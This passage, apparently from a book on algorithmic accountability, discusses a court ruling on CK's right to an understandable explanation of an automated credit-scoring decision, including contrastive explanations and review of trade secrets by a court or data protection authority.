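Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet the duty. The Court reasoned that the law requires information to be concise and easy to understand, and that the law's purpose is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. People can't contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it.

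In the terms of the earlier chapters, a full trace is not an adequate explanation if it is too long or technical for the person who receives it. The ruling still allows a company to disclose its formula. A list of three short rules might satisfy the Court's test by itself, though the judges did not consider such a case.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is close to a contrastive explanation. If a lender told a refused applicant that lower debts would have led to approval, the applicant could dispute the debt figure but might not learn what other changes would also have reversed the decision.

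CK also had reason to doubt what she had been told. The Court held that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score she had received, the agency had to explain the difference. If the agency believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

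This procedure lets an official check a company's account without publishing the code. It still depends on someone like CK noticing a problem and bringing a case. Kroll and colleagues observe that people who see only the decisions made about them cannot tell whether a rule discriminates, because that requires comparing many people's results.
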